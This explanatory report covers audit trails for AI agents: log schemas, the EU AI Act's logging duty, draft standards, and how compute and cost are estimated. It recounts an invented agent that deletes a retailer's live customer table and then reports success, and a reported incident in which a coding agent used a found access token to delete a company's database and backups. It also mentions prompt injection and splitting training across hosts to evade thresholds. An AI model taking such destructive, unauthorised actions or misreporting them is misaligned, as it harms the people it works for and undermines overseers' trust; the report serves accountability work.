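# Audit trails for AI systems: recording compute, cost, data access and deployment decisions

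## What an audit trail is and who needs one

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the record's maker can check them. IT departments have kept such records for decades, mostly of what people do, such as logging in, failing to log in or opening a file. Companies now use AI systems for some of the work people did, and when one of these systems causes damage, the company often cannot establish which version of the model was running, which data influenced it or who approved its release. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) attributes this to records that are scattered across separate tools, configuration files and email threads, or were never made.

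Such a trail should record four kinds of facts. Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, and cost is what its owner pays for the work. Data access covers which records the system read, changed, copied or deleted, and whose permission it used. Deployment decisions are people's choices to put a particular model to use, including who approved it, for what purpose and within what limits. These include decisions about internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, before or without public release. Compute, cost and data access can be recorded automatically, but people make deployment decisions in meetings or emails, so the system has no record of them unless someone enters one.

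### How an agent acts

Much of the difficulty comes from agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools. According to *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the customer's software first sends the language model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a program, query a database or use an outside service. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Bolin (2026) writes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one instruction.

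Every tool call passes from the model to the software that executes it, and can be logged at that point. Who can log it there depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run on the customer's own systems, so the customer can log each step as it happens. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and may complete several searches before the customer receives a reply. The customer then sees what ran and what came back only afterward. In both cases, the conversation doesn't capture everything the tool did, because the model receives only what the tool returns. If a database returns "done", the conversation will show only that word as the result.

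### Logs, telemetry, transcripts and audit trails

A log is a list of events that a system records automatically as they happen. People often use "log" and "audit trail" interchangeably. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, also treats them as synonyms, though it requires the trail to be independently verifiable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the two separately. Its glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Its fullest definition of an *audit trail* also requires the record to be sufficient for a reader to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result.

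For AI systems, Ojewale and colleagues add two requirements. The trail must be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes to the record, though the design may not prevent them. It must also link technical events to the people responsible for them by recording approvals and exceptions alongside machine-generated data. By that standard, even a detailed database log is not an audit trail, because it doesn't record which manager approved an agent's access to the database.

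Telemetry is continuous measurement, for example of a server's load or an account's spending. It is good at showing that something has changed, but not who changed it. NIST's *Audit Trails*, a chapter of an early handbook on computer security, treats performance records as a complement to the trail. In its example, a sudden rise in disk use may point to a security problem, and an investigator then turns to the event records to find the cause. The same chapter distinguishes the trail from auditing, which is the review of an organisation's controls.

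A transcript is the full text of one agent run: the instructions, the outputs, the tool calls, the results and, where someone keeps it, the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's coding agent resends the whole conversation with each request, as Bolin explains, so the last request of a short run is nearly a transcript. But it lacks the model's full reasoning in readable form, because the customer receives only a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Once a conversation grows past a set length, the software also replaces it with a shorter list of items, so a company that saved only the final request of a long run would lose the beginning.

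Unlike an audit trail, a model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, test results and limits at the time of release. Ojewale and colleagues class model cards as snapshots. A model card may help show what a buyer knew when choosing the model, but it doesn't record what the model did on a given day.

### Who can see what

Six kinds of reader may want these records. The principal is the person or organisation that authorises an AI system to act on their behalf. The deployer puts the system to use, and often did not train the model behind it. The developer trains the model and releases or operates it. A cloud host rents out the computers and databases involved. An outside auditor examines the records independently of the people who made them. A regulator is a public authority with power over some part of the activity. One organisation can have several of these roles.

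What each party can see depends mostly on its place in the cycle of calls and results. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever runs an agent has its inputs and outputs by default. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its tool, and a provider of computing power can notice deployments large enough to consume significant resources. The table applies this to a common arrangement, in which a deployer builds an agent on a model that the developer hosts. Contracts and product settings can change any of the entries.

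| Reader | Typically sees live | Typically sees later | Typically does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Progress messages, requests for approval, the final answer | The changed files or data, and whatever the deployer passes on | Individual tool calls, unless the product displays them |
| Deployer | Tool calls that its own software runs, and their results | Its own logs and bills; calls that ran on the developer's servers | The model's full reasoning, where the developer returns only a summary |
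| Developer | Text entering and leaving the hosted model; compute used | The same text, if the contract lets the developer keep it | What a tool did inside the customer's systems, beyond the result it returned |
| Cloud host | Requests to its own service; load on its machines | Its own request logs and billing records | The task behind a request, and often whether a person, a script or an agent sent it |
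| Outside auditor | Nothing | Records that the client hands over | Records that the client never made or holds back |
| Regulator | Nothing, in most sectors | Incident reports, and records it demands | Everyday activity |

Those with access to information don't always store it. Chan and colleagues note that a company running an AI system may choose not to keep the data that passes through it, to protect users' privacy, and that some cloud providers sell "no-logging" terms to business customers. Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours when they wrote. OpenAI offers a comparable arrangement called Zero Data Retention. According to Bolin, OpenAI keeps the customer's decryption key but none of the customer's data. A developer in that position may observe an incident and have no record of it a week later.

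The regulator's row has exceptions too. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up one trader's activity across several brokers. Chan and colleagues cite this as a case where a regulator routinely needs identifiable records, and they suggest that AI agents in financial trading should be monitored at least as strictly as human traders.

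Their wider, three-part proposal is to increase visibility, their term for information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

- Agent identifiers are marks on an agent's outputs, such as a label on each request it sends, which tell the other party that an agent is involved and possibly which one. An identifier can carry further information about the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people answerable for it.
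- Real-time monitoring is the same thing as live monitoring: examining events while the system runs, early enough to intervene. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a forbidden tool, and it requires no stored record at all.
- Activity logs preserve some of an agent's inputs and outputs, so that an investigator can later tie an action to its source. Some harms emerge slowly, and logs may therefore have to outlast the agent that produced them.

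The paper offers several designs but tests none of them, and it recommends further study rather than immediate adoption. One reason for caution is that records of an agent handling someone's affairs are also records about that person. Another is that anyone can download an openly released model and run it privately, with no company in between to record what it does. For such cases the paper suggests relying on cloud hosts and on tool providers, who could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post that summarises the paper under the same title, Chan adds that information doesn't reduce risk until somebody has a process for acting on it.

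### An invented example: the retailer's customer table

In this invented example, an online retailer keeps its customers' names, addresses and order histories in one table of a database run by a cloud host. Many customers have registered twice, so the retailer's operations manager instructs an agent to remove the duplicate records. The retailer built the agent on a developer's hosted model and executes the tool calls in its own software, so it is both principal and deployer. The agent reads the table, writes a cleaned copy and compares the two. It then deletes the original, which is the live table the shop uses to take orders, and the shop stops working. In its final message, the agent reports that the duplicates are gone.

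A similar, real incident happened in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Crane said that a coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud host Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. According to Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's machine, and the service accepted its request as it would have accepted one from an ordinary script. The backups had only looked unavailable on screen, and Railway recovered the data. Both accounts come from interested parties. They probably differ over the backups because Crane could see Railway's interface, while Railway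 could see its own storage.

The owner of the hypothetical retailer would first ask whether the host can restore the table and whether the agent touched anything else. The owner would then ask what the manager's exact instruction was, which account the agent used, why that account could delete a live table, and whether any person had a chance to stop it. The owner would also want to know what the run cost and whether the agent is still running.

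The model's developer would ask which version of the model handled the task and what text it received, including the retailer's descriptions of its tools. If the live table had a name like "customers_old", or if a tool returned a misleading result, the fault may lie in the retailer's set-up. If the instructions plainly forbade deletion, the developer has a defect to investigate and would want to know whether other customers have encountered it.

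A data-protection regulator would care less about the lost orders than about the people whose records were in the table. It would ask who decided that an agent could work on live personal data, what risks they weighed, whether a copy of the data left the company, and how long the retailer took to notice. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators there need much the same information: the model version and settings in force at the time, the approvals behind them, and any emergency changes made since, with the name of whoever authorised each.

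No single party in the retailer's case could answer all of this from its own records. The retailer has the instruction and the account, the developer has the model version and perhaps the reasoning, and the host has the exact time of the deletion.

### Five questions about any record

If the retailer produces a record of the afternoon, how useful it is depends on the answers to five questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

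1. Was the event recorded? If the retailer's software never logged tool calls, the only evidence may be a line at the cloud host showing that some account deleted a table.
2. Is the record unaltered? Integrity is the property that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the system wrote them. The engineer who gave the agent its access may also have the power to edit the log, and has a motive to do so.
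3. Is the record complete? Completeness is the property that the system recorded every event it should have recorded. Each entry in the retailer's log may be genuine while the agent also used a second connection to the database that no software was watching.
4. Did anyone notice in time? Reconstruction means working out afterwards, from records, what happened and in what order. It can tell the retailer how the table disappeared, but only live monitoring could have saved it, and a person reading along is no match for a deletion that takes seconds. NIST judged manual review in real time almost never feasible on large systems, at a time when the users were human.
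5. Does the record explain the act? The retailer may be able to prove that the agent deleted the table, with which account and at what second, and still not know whether the model mistook the live table for a spare copy or treated deletion as the last step of the job. Chan and colleagues keep visibility apart from explainability, the question of why a system produced a particular output. A reasoning trace may seem to bridge the two. It is also text that the model generated, and the retailer would need some ground for believing that it describes what led to the deletion.

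## What each log entry should contain

The retailer's log contains only what someone decided to record before the incident. An entry reading "table deleted, 14:32" may be genuine but omit who allowed the deletion, which safety rules the software applied first and what the agent had read beforehand. Nobody can reliably add those facts a week later, so an organisation has to choose its schema, the fixed list of fields in every entry, before an incident happens.

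In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a log schema for agents. They argue that agents fail mostly through a wrong sequence of actions rather than a single wrong answer, so an investigator needs to know the circumstances of each step as well as the step itself. Their software writes an entry for each action, such as a tool call, an approval or a handover to another agent.

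### The eight fields

1. Intent is the action that the model proposed, with the name of the tool and the arguments the model supplied. It is intent in a narrow sense, because the schema deliberately omits the model's reasoning, for reasons that belong to the section "What records can say about why a model acted".
2. Policy evaluation covers the guardrails, which are automatic rules that software applies before an action runs. The field names each guardrail, its verdict (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the policy in force at that moment.
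3. Human approval records whether a person authorised the action, who it was, when, and the exact prompt on that person's screen. The prompt matters because a manager who clicks "yes" to "Remove duplicates?" has not agreed to "Delete the live customer table?". Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since any program can write a name into a text field.
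4. Execution is the command that actually ran, with its exact parameters.
5. Effects are what changed as a result: the value the tool returned, the difference in the data, or an error. This field is for observable outcomes. The retailer's agent reported at the end that the duplicates were gone, and that message is the agent's interpretation, so it doesn't belong here.
6. Context provenance lists the documents and earlier tool results that fed into the step, each with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the content. It also names the environment, for example whether the agent was working on a rehearsal copy ("staging") or the live system ("production").
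7. Code provenance holds hashes of the agent program, of the software around each tool and of any add-on packages. An engineer can use them to check whether an update the day before had changed how a tool behaves.
8. Delegation provenance applies when one agent passes work to another. It identifies the agent that made the request, points to the matching entry in that agent's log and states how much authority the first agent handed over.

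The retailer would want to record both intent and execution, because comparing them can help locate a fault. Suppose the model issued a request to delete a table called "customers_old", and the retailer's software translated that name into the address of the live table. The two fields would differ, and the fault would lie in the translation. If both fields name the live table, the investigator can check context provenance for whatever led the model to select it.

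Hashes save space and keep sensitive text out of the log, but nobody can turn a hash back into the document. The retailer could prove that the agent had read a particular page of database notes only if it had also kept the page.

Many entries will have blank fields. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed five recorded runs of a coding agent, SWE-agent, through their system, the 38 events were all shell commands, file edits and file reads, with no approvals or delegations. A blank approval field could mean that nobody approved the step, that the step needed no approval, or that the software never recorded approvals. The schema is much more useful if the software records which of these applies.

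The extra detail takes up little storage. In a test with artificial events, structured entries averaged 476 bytes and plain ones 272, so a structured log of a 10,000-step run would need less than five megabytes, excluding any full documents the organisation keeps alongside it.

### Adding the model, the tokens and the account

None of the eight fields records a price or a count of tokens, the word fragments that language models process and developers usually charge for. An investigator could use these entries to establish that the agent deleted the table, but not to work out how much the agent's work that afternoon cost.

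The definitions leave out other information that the parties in the retailer's case wanted. Code provenance covers software that the retailer can inspect and hash, but the model runs on the developer's servers, so its version needs its own field. The definitions also omit the account that the agent used and the manager's original instruction. An engineer could record both in the execution and context fields, but the schema doesn't require it.

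OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, defines some of the fields an entry needs. It records each timed operation as a span, and all spans from the same task share a trace identifier. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the field names for model calls. The field `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the model requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name of the model that generated the response. The fields `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` hold the number of tokens, or units of text, in the input and output. The project still labelled these conventions as in development in 2025, so an entry should also state which version it follows.

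The eight fields describe an action, but tokens are counted per model call, and one model reply can request several tool calls. A retailer that copied the token count into the entry for each tool call would count the same tokens several times. It is safer to store the count once, with the model call, and link each action's entry to it.

The table combines the two approaches in one entry for the moment of deletion. All values are invented. The first nine rows follow the Flight Recorder, the next three follow OpenTelemetry, and the retailer would have to add the last two itself.

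| Field | Value in the retailer's entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 14:32:07 UTC, step 41 | When did this happen, and after what? |
| Intent | Tool "delete_table", argument "customers" | What did the model ask for? |
| Policy evaluation | Rule on destructive commands: allow; policy version 12 | Did a safeguard run, and what was its verdict? |
| Human approval | Policy did not require it; nobody asked | Did a person have a chance to stop it? |
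| Execution | DROP TABLE customers | What actually ran? |
| Effects | Returned "done"; 412,000 rows gone | What changed? |
| Context provenance | Result of the comparison at step 40, with hash; production | What had the agent read, and where was it working? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and the database tool | Which software was running? |
| Delegation provenance | None; a person started the task | Did another agent ask for this? |
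| Model | Name requested and name returned | Which model proposed the action? |
| Tokens | 18,400 in, 210 out, stored once with the model call | How much text did the model process? |
| Trace identifier | Same value on every step of the task | Which other entries belong to this task? |
| Account | "cleanup-agent", with permission to delete | Whose access did the agent use? |
| Instruction | "Remove the duplicate customer records", from the operations manager | What had the principal asked for? |

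In this version of the story, the retailer would notice the third and fourth rows first. They show that the rule on destructive commands allowed the deletion of a live table and that the policy didn't require a person to confirm. The retailer can fix this regardless of why the model acted as it did. The next section explains how to convert the token count into a cost, since prices differ between models and between input and output tokens.

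No standards body has prescribed this combination. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, hosts a draft format for agent audit records. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit, and they have no standing as standards. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the draft stores entries as JSON, a common text format for structured data, links them in a hash chain so that a later change to one entry shows up in the next, and makes digital signatures optional. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who are comparing the draft with their own system, criticise it for having no evaluation and no way to disclose single entries selectively.

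### How much the fields help a search

Logs of long agent runs are too big to read in full, so a schema is only useful if it helps an investigator find the right entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in artificial logs and then searching for them in two ways. One was a plain text search for words such as "guardrail", and the other was a search within a named field, for instance for every entry whose policy field names the check on destructive commands.

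They measured precision, the share of results that are relevant. In the main scenario, the agent retrieves a document containing a hidden malicious instruction, a technique called prompt injection, and then makes a harmful tool call.

| Search | Text search | Field search |
|---|---|---|
| Which guardrail evaluated the harmful action? | 0.013 (1 relevant result in 79) | 1.0 |
| Did another agent delegate the action? | 0.077 (1 relevant result in 13) | 1.0 |

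The text search did badly on delegation because it returned every entry that contained the search term. Answering the question required following a pointer from the harmful action back to the entry that prompted it, which a text search cannot do. In another scenario, an agent confused the staging and production systems. A text search for "staging" returned two entries, one of them irrelevant, while a search of the environment field returned only the relevant one.

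The perfect scores are much weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so they knew in advance which field held each answer. They ran the search test only once, on artificial events and without outside investigators. The low scores also depend on the set-up. A precision of 0.013 means that only one of the 79 entries matching the search words was relevant, and the same method would have scored higher on a log with fewer routine guardrail checks.

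The baseline was also easy to beat, because it was a plain JSON log that the researchers searched as if it were ordinary prose. Many companies already load such logs into software that can filter by field, but the paper doesn't compare its schema with any of these products. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge most of this and add that part of the improvement came from the search software rather than the schema.

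The test supports the claim that an investigator gets fewer false matches when "delegation" is a field rather than a word that may appear anywhere in the log. It doesn't show whether the fields are accurate. If an engineer had mislabelled the retailer's live database as "staging", a search of the environment field would have returned the wrong entries.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law leaves most of these choices to companies. The EU AI Act places its logging duty on high-risk systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and others because they are part of a product that already falls under safety law, such as a medical device. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three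 purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or has undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. By that definition the retailer, not the developer of the underlying model, would be the provider of the clean-up agent. But the logging duty probably wouldn't apply here, because removing duplicate customer records isn't one of the high-risk uses.

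Article 12 prescribes actual fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use, with date and time;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
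- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The reference database and the input data roughly correspond to context provenance in the Flight Recorder, and the people who verify a match roughly correspond to a human approver. The log has to include input data only for matches. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, Article 12(3) doesn't require it to keep the image, so an investigator may find no trace of the error. Keeping every face would make such errors visible, but it would also create a permanent record of everyone who walked past.

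For every other high-risk system, Article 12 sets out three purposes that logs must serve but doesn't list required fields. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must log events relevant to risk, but Article 12 doesn't specify whether an entry needs the model version, the applicant's file or the name of the recruiter who overrode the ranking. Two competitors could keep very different records and both claim to comply. A regulator who found one of the records inadequate would have to show that it failed to serve one of the three purposes.

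Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data-protection law can favour shorter periods, and the section "Who may read the records, and who answers for what they show" discusses this conflict. The duty covers only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, so it excludes logs that only a cloud host or the underlying model's developer holds.

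None of this is in force yet. *Article 12*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated edition of the text, dates the logging duty from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

### What the two logging standards add

Two draft standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging and its European companion prEN 18229-1, supply some of the detail that Article 12 lacks. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard contains the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act. This arrangement follows the Vienna Agreement, which the international and European standards bodies have used since 1991 to avoid duplicate projects.

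The European draft incorporates ISO/IEC 24970 into its requirements by reference, and an annex maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard of this kind, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

ISO/IEC 24970 comes closest to a general list of fields. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of that standard that the European Committee for Standardization released for comment, lists the typical parts that a log entry "can include": a timestamp, an identifier for whatever produced the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft lets providers choose which events to log according to risk, but it requires them to justify their criteria, the precision of their timestamps and any storage limits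 in the technical documentation. They must also specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. A regulator could use that documentation to check a provider's reasoning even where no rule requires a particular field.

The draft groups the triggers for logging by whether they come from ordinary operation, automated monitoring or human oversight. Ordinary operation includes events such as a user's request, its outcome or a software error, while monitoring may detect an attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what the entries should contain, including error codes and messages, the severity and impact of the error, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

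That list suits systems that break down, but the retailer's agent kept working. The database carried out a valid command and returned "done", so there was no error code, retry or fallback to record. A log built around errors might have recorded the afternoon's most harmful event as a routine success. Logging the user's request and its outcome would capture more, but recording the permission check and the missing approval would still require fields like those in the Flight Recorder.

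The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, explains how a provider should decide which events to log for each of the three purposes in Article 12. Several of its provisions are relevant to the retailer's questions.

- An event can be something that failed to happen, if someone expected it. An approval that never arrived would count.
- Changes in resource use, such as processor load or bandwidth, are among the examples of events. That brings compute into the log as a sign of unusual behaviour, though not as an account of spending.
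- Traceability means that an authority or provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify two things: that the system matched the version placed on the market, and that it stayed within its intended purpose.
- Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a slow harm, that could be far longer than six months.

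The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", following an older security standard. This definition combines two properties that the first section treats separately, so a buyer should ask which one a supplier means by "log integrity".

According to the latest reports, neither standard was finished in Europe. Smith wrote in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached enquiry, the stage when national standards bodies and other interested parties comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, cites the international text as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN opened the enquiry on prEN 18229-1 on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard at the end of May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the first of the Act's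 two dates, and any delay would shorten that time.

prEN 18229-1 may be delayed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the first European standard written to support the Act, on quality management, was approved only in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that the European bodies have adopted to speed up the work. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive result, the draft can skip the formal vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes that route, providers would have their standard sooner, but the first edition could still contain a gap that was pointed out during the enquiry.

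## How compute and cost can be measured and reported

The entry for step 41 of the retailer's clean-up records 18,400 input tokens and 210 output tokens, but no price. The retailer can convert those counts to dollars with the developer's price list. To convert them to electricity or computation, it would need facts about the model and the data centre that the retailer usually doesn't have. The other parties have the same difficulty with different units, because each measures what it charges or pays for and has to estimate the rest.

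### Five units and who measures them

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. An accelerator-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). Text is measured in tokens, energy in watt-hours, and cost in money.

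| Unit | Who measures it directly | Who has to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Hardly anyone during normal work | The developer, from the model's design or from chip time; the cloud host, from chip time alone |
| Accelerator-hours | The cloud host, or a developer with its own data centre | Customers who pay by the token |
| Tokens | The developer, which returns the count to the deployer with each reply | A cloud host that only rents out chips |
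| Energy | Whoever runs the data centre | A developer that rents its chips; all customers |
| Money | The buyer and the seller | Everyone else; the buyer also has to guess what the service cost the seller |

Laws use operations as the unit of compute, but people rarely measure them. Developers calculate the number instead, because counting operations with profiling software slows the chip badly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one such tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

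### Estimating a training run

The usual approximation for training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation, or four operations.

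For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

- C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.
- A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 9 × 10^10 seconds, or 25 million hours.
- A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish in about 52 days.
- At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $50 million.

The first line depends only on the model and its data, but the others depend on how well the engineers use the chips. If the chips spent more time waiting for data and their sustained speed fell to 3 × 10^14, C would stay the same while the cost rose to about $67 million. A dollar figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of a training run unless the report also gives the chips' sustained speed and rental price.

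The formula works best for a single pass of ordinary training through a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's specialised parts. For these models, N should be the number of parameters active for each token. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion were active, C would drop to 3.6 × 10^24, a tenth of the first answer. An estimate based only on a model's advertised size could be ten times too high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this design among the reasons it is unclear which compute should count for regulation.

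Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, undercounting. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and developers discard many attempts. Suppose the model learns from one in every ten tokens it generates. For each token it learns from, generation takes 20N operations and learning takes 6N, so a developer that applied 6ND only to those tokens would report less than a quarter of the work. The formula also omits abandoned experiments, restarts after hardware failures, and the extra computation that long documents need because the model relates each token to the ones before it.

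Developers can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' sustained speed. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European Commission's guidelines accept both methods, provided the estimate is within a 30 percent margin of error. Using both is worthwhile because a gap between the estimates can reveal uncounted work. If the formula implies 25 million chip-hours and the cluster's records show 40 million at the same speed, the difference may come from reinforcement learning, failed runs or a second model.

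### Costing an agent's run

On the retailer's side, each request contains the whole conversation so far. If the first request contained 2,400 tokens and each later one added 400 (210 from the model's last reply and 190 from the tool's result), the 41st contained 18,400 tokens, as in the log. Over all 41 requests, the model received 426,400 tokens and generated 8,610.

Most of those input tokens are repeats. Many developers offer caching, which means they store the results of processing text and charge less when the same text is sent again. Prices change often, so the table uses assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

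| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 18,400 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Repeated input | 408,000 | $1.22 | $0.12 |
| Output | 8,610 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Total | 435,010 | $1.41 | $0.31 |

The same number of tokens costs over four times as much without the cache. The log entry in the previous section has one count for all input, so a reader can't tell which of the two totals is right. The entry needs a separate field for cached tokens and the date of the price list that applied. Some developers also charge extra for putting text into the cache. Caches expire too, so if an agent waits an hour for a manager's approval, its input may be billed at the full price when it resumes.

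The cost of sub-agents is easy to miss because the main agent's transcript might contain only their final reports. If the main agent had handed parts of the comparison to three sub-agents, each with a conversation as long as its own, the whole job would have cost $1.23. A retailer that added up the calls in the main transcript would find $0.31 and miss three quarters of the spending. The trace identifier prevents this if every sub-agent's calls include it.

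Developers generally charge for a model's reasoning at the output price, even when the customer receives only a summary of it. In that case, the customer can't recount the tokens and has to accept the developer's number. Token counts are also a bad way to compare models from different developers, since each developer's software divides text into tokens differently. The cost of finishing the same task is a better comparison.

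### Meters, bills and caps

A company can track what its agents spend with a live meter or a delayed bill. A live meter is a running total that rises with each call. The retailer could build one by multiplying the token counts in each reply by the listed prices. A delayed bill is the developer's or host's statement of charges, which may appear hours later on a usage page or at the end of the month. The bill is better evidence of what the retailer owes, but it comes too late to help stop an agent. The two should agree, and the section "Showing that nothing is missing from a record" explains what a gap between them can reveal.

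An enforced cap refuses further requests once spending reaches a limit. Products often offer a "budget" that only sends an email at that point, so spending can continue overnight. An enforced cap can also act late if its spending figures are out of date. If a group of agents spends $40 an hour and the host updates its charges every six hours, the group can overshoot its limit by $240 before the cap takes effect. Even with a live meter, the software can't calculate the cost of a call until the model has finished writing. A strict cap therefore has to reserve the price of the longest reply it allows before sending the request, and release the unused part later.

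Spending limits guard against runaway loops but do little to prevent a single destructive action, because one call can cost too little to reach the limit. For example, the call that deleted the retailer's customer table cost about one cent at the prices above.

### Measuring energy

Energy figures depend heavily on what the measurer includes. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, which it says is less energy than watching nine seconds of television. Google measured this in its own data centres and counted the AI chips, the computers that house them, idle machines kept ready for higher demand, and overheads such as cooling. A figure for the chips alone would have been lower.

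The boundary still leaves out training, the network between the data centre and the user, and the user's own device. Leaving out training matters less the more prompts the model answers. If each chip in the example above drew one kilowatt, including its share of the building's overhead, training would use 25,000 megawatt-hours over its 25 million chip-hours. Spread over a trillion prompts, that would add 0.025 watt-hours to each, about a tenth of Google's figure. Spread over 100 billion prompts, it would roughly double the total per prompt.

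The number is also a median for text prompts, so half of them used more, and it is a poor guide to the energy used by image generation or by an agent that makes 41 calls with a growing conversation. It also goes out of date quickly. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. The retailer can't measure the energy itself because the electricity meter is in another company's data center.

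### What a cloud host can infer

Early proposals for checking large training runs relied on records from the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that software built into the chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove to an inspector how those weights were produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Inspectors would not need to see the model or its data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that the companies that rent out computing power keep the records instead. These companies would verify who their customers are, account for the compute each customer uses, and classify the work it is used for.

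A host can do much of the accounting from its billing records. It knows who rented how many chips, for how long and with what connections between them. If the chips in the training example had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, they could have performed at most 9 × 10^25 operations in 25 million chip-hours. They actually performed 3.6 × 10^25, because they averaged 40 percent of their peak speed. The host's figure is therefore an upper limit and may be several times too high.

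The host can get some idea of what the chips were doing by measuring the volume and timing of network traffic, without reading its contents. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to combine their results each time they adjust the parameters, so they exchange large bursts of data at regular intervals. Chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups, with little data passing between groups.

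Each host sees only its own customers, so a developer could split a training run between several hosts to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari call this compute structuring. The hosts could still identify the whole run together, but only if each can recognise training on its own machines.

### Telling training from inference

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. Since legal thresholds count training compute, a host or inspector needs to distinguish training from inference, possibly when someone is trying to disguise one as the other. Several research groups tested this in 2026.

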